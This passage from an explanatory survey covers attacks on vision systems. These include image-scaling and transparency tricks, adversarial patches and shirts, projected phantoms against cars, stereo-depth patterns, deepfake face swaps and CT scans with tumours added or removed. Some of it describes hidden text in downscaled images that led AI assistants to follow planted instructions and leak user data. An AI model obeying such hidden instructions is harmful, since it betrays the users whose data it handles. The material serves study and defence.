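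The team suggests choosing frames by their relevance to the user's question, running a separate image model over some randomly chosen frames, and giving visual features more weight in the final answer. The first two would address gaps in sampling, but running the separate model requires extra computation, and the team gives no test results for any of the three. A system that has to find short events still needs more frames. Choosing frames at random protects a system from an attacker who has learned its sampling rule, but 16 random frames leave most of a two-minute video unexamined.

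There is less evidence about commercial services. Cao and colleagues tested none, but they say that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also took 16 evenly spaced frames per video. They cite a 2023 Google report for this, and the model is now out of date, so the remark is weak evidence about current products. Google may also have changed its Cloud Video Intelligence service since April 2017. Still, Zhang and colleagues' attack on Qwen3-VL showed that frame selection matters in newer models too.

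### A second picture that appears on shrinking

The same principle applies within a single image when software shrinks it to fit the model. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one original pixel for each pixel of the small picture and discards the rest. Shrinking a photograph from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224 therefore keeps one pixel from each 4 by 4 block, or one in 16.

Suppose one of these blocks has an even brightness of 200, and the attacker sets the surviving pixel to 40. The average brightness of the block becomes

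(15 × 200 + 40) / 16 = 190

A person looking at the full-size picture sees a slightly darker patch, while the model receives a pixel with a brightness of 40. If the attacker does this in every block, the pixels the model receives form a complete second picture.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, automated the attack for common scaling methods, including ones that combine several pixels. If S is the original picture, T the hidden one and Δ the change, their program solves

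minimise ‖Δ‖² subject to |scale(S + Δ) − T| ≤ ε at every pixel

The attack changes the original picture as little as possible while making the shrunken version match the target picture within a small tolerance. The usual scaling methods are fixed weighted sums of pixels, so standard optimisation software can find this change. In the main example, a picture of a sheep became a picture of a wolf when shrunk, and a sample program included with the Caffe machine-learning software labelled it "White Wolf".

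The attacker needs to know the target size and the scaling method, but there are few common choices. Xiao and colleagues tried the likely combinations on cloud services from Microsoft, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, using about 150 test pictures. They then hid the same picture of a sheep in 935 photographs of other things. Three of the services gave "sheep" or "goat" the highest score every time. Microsoft's service returned several kinds of description, and tagged more than 60% of the pictures "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. After the team reported the problem, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and began working on fixes, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions.

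Systems with a fixed camera can also depend on scaling. Xiao and colleagues note that the chipmaker NVIDIA offered self-driving models that took pictures of 200 by 66 pixels, although none of the cameras it recommended produced that size. An attacker would still need access to the image data between the camera and the scaling step. A printed version of the sheep picture would not work reliably, because the pixels in the camera's image would not line up with the altered ones.

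If the software crops or blurs the picture before shrinking it, the attacker has to know about those steps and allow for them, because they change the pixels that survive. Hiding a dark picture in a white one also leaves visible dots, and a picture only slightly larger than the model's input has too few spare pixels to hide anything.

### Using every pixel

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, explained which scaling methods are vulnerable. Let β be the reduction in each direction and σ the width, in pixels, of the window from which the software computes each new pixel. For a square picture, the share r of the original pixels that affect the result is at most

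r ≤ (σ/β)²

Nearest-neighbour scaling has a window one pixel wide, so with β = 4 the share of pixels used is 1/16, as in the example. Two other common methods, bilinear and bicubic scaling, had windows of 2 and 4 pixels in the OpenCV and TensorFlow software that the team examined. At a fourfold reduction, bilinear scaling uses at most a quarter of the pixels, while bicubic scaling can use all of them. At an eightfold reduction, these shares fall to 1/16 and 1/4. An attacker can therefore weaken either method by supplying a larger picture.

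To test whether people notice the hidden picture, the team also showed altered images to 36 people and asked what was in them. With the OpenCV and TensorFlow methods, participants missed most of the attacks when the reduction was more than fivefold.

The fix is to use a larger window for larger reductions, so that every pixel affects the result. Area scaling does this by averaging the whole block. In the example above, it would produce a brightness of 190, roughly what the viewer sees, instead of 40. To lower the average to 40, the attacker would have to change at least 13 of the 16 pixels, leaving little of the original.

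Quiring and colleagues confirmed this with attacks designed against area scaling. The attacks always produced the intended label, but they overwrote so much of the original that the hidden picture was visible. Pillow, another widely used image library, already widened its windows for every method except nearest-neighbour. The participants noticed every attack on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling.

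Averaging can still leave faint traces of the hidden picture, which in some cases are enough to make the classifier give the wrong label. The team therefore built a second defence, which replaces each pixel that the scaling will use with the median of its neighbours. It restored the original label for at least 99.6% of the attack images and left the label unchanged for about 99% of ordinary ones. Attackers who knew about the filter had to rewrite around 40% of the pixels near each one used in scaling to begin succeeding, and rewriting 20% already left obvious marks. The filter takes far less time to run than the classifier.

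*Downscaling Attack and Defense* recommends antialiasing, a standard option that smooths the picture before shrinking it. In tests, this removed the threat completely and reduced performance by a couple of percent. A system can also reject suspicious pictures. According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, detectors reliably caught attacks that replaced the whole shrunken picture, even when the attacker knew about the detectors. They also did well when the attacker changed only a small part of it.

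Attacks on machine learning rarely have a complete solution like this one. Quiring and colleagues attribute it to the simplicity of image scaling, which people can analyse fully, though they cannot yet do the same for a large neural network.

A fix exists, but not everyone uses it. In August 2020 Konrad Rieck, one of the team, said in a press release from TU Braunschweig (2020) that nobody had reported a real attack of this kind so far. Five years later, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that widely used products were still vulnerable. Its *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures that look harmless at full size but reveal hidden text when the software shrinks them. The affected products included Google Assistant, Genspark and Google's Gemini, which was vulnerable through its website, programming interface and command-line tool. Some of the systems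 followed instructions in the hidden text, and in one demonstration the researchers extracted a user's private data. These were the firm's own tests, not attacks by criminals.

CyberInsider's *Invisible image hack tricks AI tools into leaking sensitive user data* reports that Trail of Bits advised developers to limit the size of uploads and not shrink them at all. This is simpler than improving the scaling. The firm also advised developers to show users the exact image the model will receive, and to ask for confirmation before any sensitive action. Showing the processed image helps with more than scaling, because it gives the person and the model the same input. It can't help when nobody is looking at the images, as in a system that sorts thousands of them overnight.

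### A picture under a transparent layer

A PNG file can store four numbers for each pixel: red, green, blue and alpha, which sets how opaque the pixel is. A browser or image viewer uses alpha to blend the pixel with the page behind it, but many vision systems drop alpha and read only the colours. In *Transparency Attacks*, McKee and Noever (2024) used this difference to store one picture in the colours, which the model reads, and make another appear to people when alpha is applied.

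For a grey pixel of brightness c on a white page, the viewer sees

α·c + (1 − α)·255

with α between 0 (fully transparent) and 1 (fully opaque). Suppose the hidden picture has a brightness of 40 at some point, and the attacker wants people to see 200 there. Setting α to about 0.26 achieves this, because 0.26 × 40 + 0.74 × 255 is roughly 200. Software that drops alpha reads 40. This is the insertion formula again, but here the viewer's software does the blending and the model receives one of the two pictures unmixed.

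The formula also explains the attack's main weakness, which is that the hidden picture has to be at least as dark as the visible one at every point, because a person sees something between c and white whatever the value of α. The disguise would also fail on a black page, where the same pixel would have a brightness of about 10 instead of 200. McKee and Noever report both problems. Their method worked with greyscale pictures whose tones roughly matched, often needed adjustment by hand, and could reveal the hidden layer in an image viewer with a dark background.

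Within those limits, the attack worked on very different models. In one case, people saw an airliner at an airport gate, while the January 2024 version of ChatGPT described a mushroom cloud. In another, a model labeled a picture of a tank "bridge". The attack also worked on more than a dozen other models, including standard classifiers and the object detector YOLOv5. These examples show that the attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

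A follow-up, *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024), describes similar results from February 2024. Google's Gemini described a mushroom cloud where people saw a satellite view of a freeway, and GPT-4's vision model read a rising share price as a falling one. The companies may have since changed how their products handle such files.

To prevent this, the system should blend the picture onto a background before passing it to the model, as a viewer's software does, so that the model and the viewer both receive the brightness of 200. It has to use the same background as the viewer, because an attacker could otherwise exploit the difference between a white page and a black one. A stricter system can refuse partly transparent files. That would cause little disruption where pictures come straight from cameras as JPEGs, a format that has no transparency.

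## Patches, pasted objects and projections in a scene (from 2017)

Kurakin and colleagues had fooled a classifier with printed pictures, but they photographed the prints from almost directly in front. Small changes in angle or zoom often cancel the effect, because the attacker computes the alteration for one exact grid of pixels. When the camera moves, each point on the print lands on a different pixel, under different light, and the many small changes to the image no longer combine to mislead the classifier.

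### Averaging over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, solved this by computing one alteration for many views at once. They called the method expectation over transformation. Let t stand for one random combination of viewing angle, distance, lighting and camera noise. The program searches for the altered object x′ that maximises

E_t[ log P(y | t(x′)) ] − λ·E_t[ distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

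The first term is the average log-probability, over all these views, that the model gives to the target label y. The second term keeps the altered object looking like the original x, and λ sets its weight. At each step the program samples a batch of views, calculates the gradient for each and follows the average gradient.

The logarithm steers the search towards patterns that work from every side. Suppose one pattern gives the target label a probability of 99% from the front and 10% from the side, while another gives it 50% from both. The first has the higher average probability, 54.5% against 50%. But its average logarithm is lower, −1.16 against −0.69, so the search ranks the second higher.

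The team applied this to a digital model of a turtle, changing the colours of its surface but not its shape, and chose "rifle" at random as the wanted label. They then had the turtle made on a colour 3D printer. They did the same with a baseball and the label "espresso". Inception v3 had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. They took 100 photographs of each altered object:

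| Object | Wanted label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, as "rifle" | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, as "espresso" | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the other wrong labels were close to the wanted one, such as "revolver" and "holster" for the turtle.

These measurements come from a physical attack, but they cover only two objects and one classifier, whose weights the team knew. The photographers walked around the objects instead of sampling viewpoints at random, and the calculation covered only a narrow range of distances. In simulation, across 200 pairings of an object with a target label, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of views on average, but the rate was much lower for some pairings. Making the attack work across a wider range of views also requires a larger change to the object's surface, which is easier to notice.

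### One sticker for any scene

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up concealment. They wanted a single sticker that would make a classifier report "toaster" in any scene, so they averaged over scenes as well as views:

p̂ = argmax_p E_(x,l,s)[ log P(y | A(p, x, l, s)) ]

A rotates and resizes the patch p by a random amount s and pastes it at a random place l in a random photograph x. This is the insertion formula with a mask that moves. Because the photographs and places vary, the pattern cannot depend on a particular background or on exact pixel positions. Karmon and colleagues' single-position patches did depend on exact pixel positions.

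In the best-known demonstration, the classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker beside the banana, it reported "toaster" with 99% confidence. The measured results come from inserting the patch digitally, with 400 test photographs for each patch size. A control, a pasted picture of a real toaster, worked far less well than the computed patch, so the effect does not come merely from adding a toaster to the scene. A patch disguised as a tie-dyed peace sign kept much of its effectiveness.

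Brown and colleagues also computed a patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth. It worked reliably only when it was much larger than patches made for one known model and one picture. The printed sticker had some effect on another company's recognition app, but only when it filled a large part of the view. They advised readers who printed it to keep it within 20 degrees of upright.

"Adversarial Patch" suggests that the attack works because a classifier has to give one label to a picture that may contain several things, so it learns to pick the most prominent. A patch can be more prominent to the model than any real object. The paper therefore predicts that an object detector, which labels each thing separately, would report a toaster at the sticker and label everything else as usual.

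### Hiding a person from a detector

To create a false object, an attacker needs to make the detector report only one false box. Hiding a real object is harder because the detector proposes many overlapping boxes, and any that remain may still mark the object. YOLOv2, a popular detector, divides the image into cells of 32 by 32 pixels and predicts five boxes in each. An image of 416 by 416 pixels has 13 × 13 cells, and therefore 845 candidate boxes. Each box has an "objectness" score for whether it contains an object, and further scores for what the object is.

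Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, designed a patch about 40 centimetres square for a person to hold against the body. They pasted it onto photographs of pedestrians, with random changes of size, angle, brightness and noise, and adjusted its pixels to minimise

L = α·L_nps + β·L_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the highest objectness score left in the image, so minimizing it suppresses the strongest remaining box. The other two terms make the pattern survive printing and filming.

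L_nps penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. For each pixel, it adds the distance to the nearest colour on a list of printable colours. In a greyscale example, a pixel of brightness 0.9 whose nearest printable value is 0.8 adds 0.1, while a printable pixel adds nothing. Without this term, the search may produce colours that print differently. Athalye and colleagues handled the same problem by including random colour errors among their views, which suits a printer whose colours vary from one print to the next.

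L_tv penalises rough texture. A pixel that differs by 0.3 from the one below it and by 0.4 from the one beside it adds √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, while a flat area adds nothing. The search therefore favours smooth blobs over fine speckle, which distance from the camera or a slight blur would average away.

Thys and colleagues measured recall, the share of people that the detector still found. Recall on the unaltered photographs is 100% by definition, because they used the detector's own boxes on those photographs as the correct answers.

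| Patch pasted on each person | People still detected |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random noise | 87.14% |
| Computed to lower the "person" score | 77.58% |
| Computed to lower both scores | 39.31% |
| Computed to lower objectness | 26.46% |

Covering part of the body with noise hid about 13 people in 100 from the detector. The best computed pattern hid about 74, so roughly 61 of those were due to the pattern itself. A patch computed to lower only the "person" score did little better than noise. In one run that lowered both scores, the patch ended up looking like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

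All of these figures come from patches pasted digitally into images. The team also filmed people holding a printed patch and judged that it worked "quite well", but did not report how often it worked. The holder had to keep it near the middle of the body, where the team had always placed it when computing the patch. The patches also worked poorly against detectors with a different design, such as Faster R-CNN.

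### A patch beside the object

Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, showed that a patch can hide objects from a detector without touching them. They used projected gradient descent, averaging over views, to maximise the detector's error on every labelled object in the image. The patch covered about 4% to 8% of the image and could appear anywhere in it.

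They scored YOLOv3, a successor to YOLOv2, by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The score also depends on how much confidence a box needs before it counts:

| Confidence needed | No patch | Earlier method (DPatch) | Lee and Kolter's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.5, the usual setting for live video | 40.9 | 26.8 | 7.2 |

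Some of the randomly placed patches must have covered objects, which would lower the score whatever the pattern. The DPatch column provides a rough estimate of this effect, because Lee and Kolter found that DPatch was only marginally better than a random image once it was limited to real colours. This suggests that covering objects explains at most about 14 of the 34 points lost at the usual setting.

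They also printed the patch on ordinary paper and held it up to a webcam. The detector stopped drawing boxes around other objects, even moving ones as long as the patch stayed still. The effect weakened with distance. A patch at the side of the view had to be larger to suppress distant objects, and it failed against those the detector was most confident about. They gave no success rates for this demonstration. Other researchers later applied the method to pictures taken from above, as *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes.

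The result contradicts what Brown and colleagues expected of detectors. Lee and Kolter plotted the candidate boxes before the detector discarded duplicates, and found that the patch had attracted most of them. A patch can have this effect because the features a detector uses for one box also include the box's surroundings. This context often helps, since a small blur on a road is more likely to be a car than a boat.

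Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) showed in *The Elephant in the Room* that pixels that are not part of an object can affect how a detector labels it, whether they are inside or outside the object's box. In one example, YOLOv3 labelled a partly hidden cat "zebra". Blacking out everything outside the cat's box did not change the label. When they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label became "cat". They then put random noise outside the box, leaving the cat unchanged, and the label became "dog".

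### Ordinary objects in unlikely places

If surroundings matter this much, an ordinary object might cause errors without any calculation. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this by cutting an elephant out of one photograph and pasting it at different places in a picture of a living room. A leading detector of the time often missed the elephant and in one place called it a chair. The detector also stopped detecting a cup and some books and changed its label for a chair to "couch", although the elephant did not touch any of them.

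The team repeated the test with randomly chosen pairs of pictures. When they pasted a keyboard into a photograph of hot dogs, the detector labelled one hot dog as a sandwich and a doughnut. Unfamiliar combinations of objects cannot be the only cause, because copying an object to another spot in its own picture also produced errors. The team ranked the results by how many new kinds of object the detector reported, so the published examples are among the most striking.

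To measure how common the effect is, they moved the pasted object across 29 pictures in steps of five pixels and compared the boxes around the original objects before and after. With a loose criterion, which required an average overlap of only half, 20.6% of positions disturbed the original detections. Much of this happened because the pasted object covered original ones. Among positions where it covered none of them, the figure was 4.5%, or 22.4% with a criterion of 99% overlap, which also counts boxes that barely moved.

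A randomly pasted object that leaves the other objects visible therefore seldom does serious damage. But an attacker who can see the detector's output can try a thousand positions and keep the one that does the most damage. The attacker would have little control over which error occurs, and a person would notice the elephant immediately.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suspect that most of these errors come from mixed features, as with the cat. Another possible cause is the clean-up step in which a detector discards weaker boxes that overlap a stronger one. If the pasted object hides the stronger box's object, a weaker box can reappear, and this change can spread to distant parts of the picture. The pasted object's cut edges may also matter, because they are unlike anything in the training photographs. An object in the real scene would not have such edges, so the results from digital images may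 not apply to physical props.

### Projected pedestrians and half-second signs

Driver-assistance systems can also mistake a picture for a solid object, even when the detector correctly recognises what it shows. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) called such pictures phantoms in *Phantom of the ADAS* and tested them on a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a camera unit that warns drivers. When they projected a pedestrian onto a closed road, the Tesla braked from 18 to 14 miles an hour. A projected road sign made the Mobileye unit issue a false notification.

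In *Demo*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) also describe hiding a phantom stop sign in nine consecutive frames of a McDonald's advertisement and playing the ad on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road, as a stand-in for a digital billboard. The Tesla stopped, acting on the camera's detection even though its other sensors could have shown that the sign had no depth. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" rule, under which a detection by one sensor is enough to trigger braking.

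The paper's summary describes phantoms that appear for "a few milliseconds", but the stop sign was on screen for 500 milliseconds. That is ten times as long as people need to take in a picture, according to the figure Hosseini and colleagues cite, so a driver looking at the screen could have seen it. The team's website lists 125 milliseconds for the Tesla test, but this may be a mix-up with Mobileye. The security company Kaspersky reports that the researchers found reaction thresholds of about 125 milliseconds for Mobileye and 400 milliseconds for Tesla.

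These tests show that two products on sale at the time reacted to phantoms. They do not measure how often cars on real roads would react, and both companies may since have changed their software. The attack produces false positives, such as a pedestrian who isn't there, and a projector gives an attacker no obvious way to hide a real pedestrian from the system.

Later work delivered the image in other ways. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes an attacker who breaks into a printing company's network and adds a faint road sign to a poster before it is printed, so nobody has to go to the poster's location to plant the image. *Ghost Attack* (2026) uses a 19th-century optical illusion against face recognition, projecting an image into free space. The attack needs neither access to the model nor a computed pattern.

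### What each method requires

The methods differ most in how much the attacker has to know about the model. An attacker using a phantom needs neither the model's weights nor a substitute model, because the attack relies on the model recognising the object the phantom depicts.

| Method | Knowledge of the model | What the attacker must do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered object (Athalye and colleagues) | Its weights | Put a specially printed object in view | Measured: 100 photographs of each of two objects |
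| Sticker (Brown and colleagues) | Its weights, or those of several similar models | Place it in view, large and nearly upright | Measured digitally; demonstrated in print |
| Person-hiding sheet (Thys and colleagues) | Its weights | Hold it at mid-body, facing the camera | Measured digitally; demonstrated in print |
| Patch beside objects (Lee and Kolter) | Its weights | Place it in view, close enough to look large | Measured digitally; demonstrated by webcam |
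| Pasted object (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | None, but its output helps in choosing a position | Edit the image | Measured digitally on 29 pictures |
| Phantom (Nassi and colleagues) | Roughly how long a picture must last | Control a projector or screen near the road | Demonstrated on two products |

The sticker is the easiest of the computed patterns to share, since anyone can print it once one person has calculated it. Phantoms leave no physical trace at the scene, and Nassi and colleagues put the cost of the equipment at a few hundred dollars.

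### Stripes that change the distance

Recent work has moved from what an object is to how far away it is. Many vehicles and robots judge depth with two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures the shift between them, d, in pixels. The distance z is then

z = f·B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels and B the gap between the cameras. With f = 700 and B = 0.3 metres, a shift of 30 pixels means a distance of 7 metres.

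Repeated patterns make the matching ambiguous. If stripes recur every 10 pixels, a stripe in the left picture matches the correct stripe in the right picture at a shift of 30 pixels, but it also matches the neighbouring stripes at 20 and 40. A shift of 20 would put the object 10.5 metres away, which could lead to a collision. A shift of 40 would put it 5.25 metres away, which could lead to needless braking.

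Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *DepthVanish*, found that a small patch of repeated texture was not enough to fool RAFT-Stereo, a modern learned system. The system estimated the patch's distance as 7.1 metres when it was actually 7 metres away. Adding regular gaps between the repeats, both across and down, raised the estimate to 14.1 metres. These simple gaps worked poorly near the camera, so the team optimised the texture and gaps together. The printed result also misled a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) searched among types of pattern instead of adjusting pixels. It tested a pattern with repeated blocks and a hollow structure by driving a ground vehicle towards it from 10 metres away to 2. In *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025), a texture covers the whole object and makes its apparent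 depth merge with the background, so a vehicle can miss the obstacle.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), a press release from September, reports that Sara Rampazzi's team, working with two Japanese universities, found the same weakness in all the sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models it tested. When the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of that vehicle to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. A small, well-placed pattern could suffice. The release gives no error figures, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with Xing and colleagues' results. The two sets of findings may be compatible, since black and white stripes are marks with regular gaps between them.

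Rampazzi stresses that this can happen without an attacker, for instance at a striped fence. A user had already reported such a case on the camera maker Luxonis's forum, in *Wrong depth estimation cased by repetitive patterns*. A robot's stereo camera measured the grilles of a fridge and a door as much closer than they were.

### Shirts and car wraps

Thys and colleagues had predicted that their patch could become a T-shirt print. By 2023 researchers had tried this, along with separate patches for the face, arms and legs, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023). Cloth is harder to use than card because it folds and stretches as the wearer moves, which changes the pattern the camera records.

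In 2026 artists and hobbyists were making such patterns to protest against automated surveillance. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, the journalist Koebler (2026) describes standing in front of a camera that drew a green box around him labelled "PERSON". The box disappeared when he held up a shirt with blurred green and pink shapes by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert, and came back when he lowered it. This was a white-box demonstration at close range, because Weckert had computed the pattern against YOLO running on his own camera. Weckert designed the shirt in response to new police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a Berlin underground station, but the police have not said which model those cameras use, and he does not claim that the shirt defeats them. He expects to need a new pattern for each version of YOLO.

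Bill Swearingen, a security professional in Kansas City, tried to get around that uncertainty by testing patterns against many models. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that he trained a program to paint patterns, test them on detection software and improve the ones that failed. He said that after about 31 million tests, it had produced patterns that defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried. Liu and colleagues' results on transfer suggest that patterns developed against many models are more likely to work on an unknown one.

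In August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen and the car channel Donut Media wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a camera made by Flock, whose equipment reads number plates for police forces. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen said afterwards, but he made the pattern himself and was judging it on a single public trial. A convincing test would involve driving the same car past the same camera many times, with the pattern, without it and with a random pattern of similar colours, and counting how often the system recorded a vehicle and its plate.

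## Deepfakes and generated objects (from 2017)

Pasted objects are usually easy to spot. Rosenfeld and colleagues' elephant had cut edges, and the "toaster" sticker clearly wasn't part of the scene. From 2017, generative models let forgers make the inserted picture fit its surroundings. In the insertion formula, the model computes a from the original image x, so a is no longer a fixed picture.

### How a generative model makes the inserted part

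The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user of that name who posted face-swapped pornography in late 2017. The program behind the early swaps has one encoder and two decoders. The encoder E compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and each decoder D turns such a list back into the face of one particular person. Training uses many pictures of persons A and B and minimises

|D_A(E(x_A)) − x_A| + |D_B(E(x_B)) − x_B|

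Each decoder learns to draw only one person. Both decoders use the same encoder, so it tends to record features that vary in the same way for both people, such as head angle, expression and lighting. To make the swap, the program encodes a frame of A and decodes it with B's decoder. The result, D_B(E(x_A)), is B's face with A's expression. The program then lays this face over the old one, matches the colours and softens the edge.

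Because the new face copies A's movements frame by frame, the lips still fit the soundtrack. Korshunov and Marcel (2018), in *DeepFakes*, tested a detector that looks for mismatches between lips and speech. Its error rate was 41.8%, where guessing would give 50%. A detector based on blur and other measures of image quality had an error rate of 3.3%, which rose to 9.0% on sharper swaps.

Korshunov and Marcel's swapping program also used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains two models against each other. The generator G turns random numbers z into a picture. The critic D, which the literature calls a discriminator, receives real and generated pictures and estimates the probability that each is real. Both models work on the same sum, which the critic tries to raise and the generator to lower:

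E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

If the critic gives real pictures 0.9 and generated ones 0.2, the sum is about −0.33. If the generator improves until the critic can't tell the two apart and gives every picture 0.5, the sum falls to −1.39. A forensic tool does the same job as the critic, so training tends to remove the flaws that such a tool would find most easily, leaving those that the critic detected poorly. *Geo-DefakeHop* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes two of these: GANs reproduce broad shapes better than fine detail, and the filters that build up the picture can leave faint repeating patterns.

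Diffusion models, which most current image generators use, learn to remove noise. Developers add noise to training pictures in many small steps and train a network to predict what they added. Starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, the network then produces a new picture. To fill a masked region of an existing photograph, a technique called inpainting, a common method combines two pictures at every step:

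x_(t−1) = m·g_(t−1) + (1 − m)·k_(t−1)

Here g is the picture after the network has removed a little noise, and k is the original photograph with that step's amount of noise added. The insertion formula is the same as before, but it is applied dozens of times instead of once. At each step the network works on the whole picture, including the real surroundings, so the light, grain and edges of the new part gradually come to match those surroundings.

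An object cut from another photograph keeps that photograph's noise, compression and lighting, and older forensic tools search for a mismatch with the rest of the image. Inpainting leaves much less of a mismatch, and investigators have no source photograph of the object to find. The remaining mistakes are often in the scene itself, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way or a building that has changed shape.

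### Face swaps that a face matcher accepts

A face matcher turns each picture of a face into a list of numbers, F, and measures how similar two lists are. It accepts a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold τ, which the operator sets according to how often the matcher may accept the wrong person. The review *Face Deepfakes* (2025) gives the usual measure of an attack, the share of N pairs that pass:

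success rate = (pairs with cos[F(enrolled face), F(attack image)] > τ) / N

Korshunov and Marcel used videos of people reciting short phrases to a camera. They chose 16 pairs of people who looked alike, with similar moustaches or hair, and swapped the faces in both directions, which gave 320 videos at each of two quality levels. The higher-quality version needed about 400 frames of each person and 12 hours of training on a data-centre processor. They enrolled each person in two well-known face matchers from genuine videos and set each matcher's threshold at the point where it wrongly accepted genuine videos as often as it wrongly rejected them.

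| Matcher | Error on genuine videos | Swaps accepted, 64 × 64 pixel faces | Swaps accepted, 128 × 128 pixel faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 0.03% | 88.75% | 85.62% |
| Facenet | 0.00% | 94.38% | 95.00% |

The matchers probably would not have confused the look-alikes without the face swaps. Each of the 32 people had one look-alike among the 31 others, so a matcher that accepted every look-alike would have wrongly accepted about 3% of impostors, a hundred times VGG's actual error. This assumes that the test compared everyone with everyone, as such tests usually do. The resemblance may still have made the swaps more convincing, because a swap keeps the original person's hair and the outline of the head.

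Newer matchers do not seem much harder to fool. The best figures come from papers about protecting photographs from face-swapping, which first measure what happens without protection. In *NullSwap* (2025), four matchers had to pick the impersonated person from a set of identities. ArcFace, a newer design than Facenet, ranked that person first for 97.6% of unprotected swaps, and the weakest of the four did so for 79.1%. *FaceSwapGuard* (2025) tested two commercial services with swaps made by FSGAN, a program it rates as worse than the leading ones at preserving identity. Face++ matched 86.4% of these swaps to the impersonated person, and Baidu matched 49.9%. Results therefore vary considerably between services, and a product's threshold may be stricter than a researcher's.

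Attackers now need much less than they used to. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) describes an attack that requires one public photo and a consumer graphics card. The program swaps the face live and sends the result to a video call as though it came from a webcam. In 108 live sessions, some genuine and some attacks, asking people to make random gestures improved detection overall, but the effect differed between attack set-ups. Gestures made with a swapped face also took longer to pass the software's check.

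### Tumours added to and removed from scans

In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested generated insertions on doctors and diagnostic software together. A CT scan is a stack of X-ray slices that forms a three-dimensional picture, and a scan of the lungs has more than 150 million points. That was far too many for a GAN of the time, so the program cuts out a cube 32 points on each side and blanks a 16-point cube in the middle. A generator fills the blank to match the surrounding tissue, and the program pastes the result back into the scan.

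The team trained two generators. One was trained only on cubes containing nodules (small round growths) at least 10 millimetres across, so it fills any blank with a growth of about that size. The other was trained only on cubes with harmless nodules under 3 millimetres, so it fills the blank with nearly healthy lung. The team had only 169 large nodules, which it rotated, flipped and shifted to make 11,323 training examples.

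To paste the result back, the program uses the insertion formula with a soft mask. At the centre of the cube the mask is

m = 1 / (1 + e^(−(h + 500)/70))

where h is the density of the generated tissue on the scanner's scale, on which water is 0. For soft tissue with a density of 0, m is 0.999 and the program copies the tissue almost unchanged. For air-filled lung at −850, m is 0.007, so the original shows through. The mask also fades towards the edges of the cube, which leaves no visible border. Scaling the cube blurs it, so the program finally adds noise of the same strength as the scan's own.

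Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, then diagnosed 80 complete scans without knowing that some were altered. The lung-cancer model that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017 also diagnosed the scans.

| Scans | Wrong diagnoses by the radiologists | Wrong diagnoses by the software |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with cancer added | 89 of 90 | 30 of 30 |
| 30 with cancer removed | 81 of 90 | 26 of 30 |
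| 10 unaltered, with cancer | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| 10 unaltered, healthy | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

According to the paper's own table, the software still found cancer in four of the scans altered to look healthy, although the paper describes it as completely fooled. The radiologists and the software were nearly always right about the unaltered scans.

The radiologists then looked at another 20 scans after learning about the attack. According to the results section, 70% of added cancers and 90% of removals still deceived them (60% and 87% in the introduction). They also suspected genuine scans of having been altered. With five scans of each kind, these percentages are rough, but the warning clearly helped more with additions, since a removed tumour leaves nothing to examine.

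Mirsky and colleagues also checked whether an attacker needs a generative model. They cut real tumours out of some scans, pasted them into others automatically, and asked one radiologist to tell ten of these from ten genuine cases. The radiologist caught all ten, because the pasted tumours cut across airways and had the wrong grain, but also rejected three of the genuine ones. The experiment shows that fooling a person takes a careful forgery. The team did not report trying the pasted tumours on the software, and a crude paste might have fooled it just as well.

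This is a digital attack, and the attacker has to get to the scan before the doctor sees it. With a hospital's permission, the team hid a small computer between a CT scanner and the hospital's network and found that it could intercept the scans, which crossed the network unencrypted.

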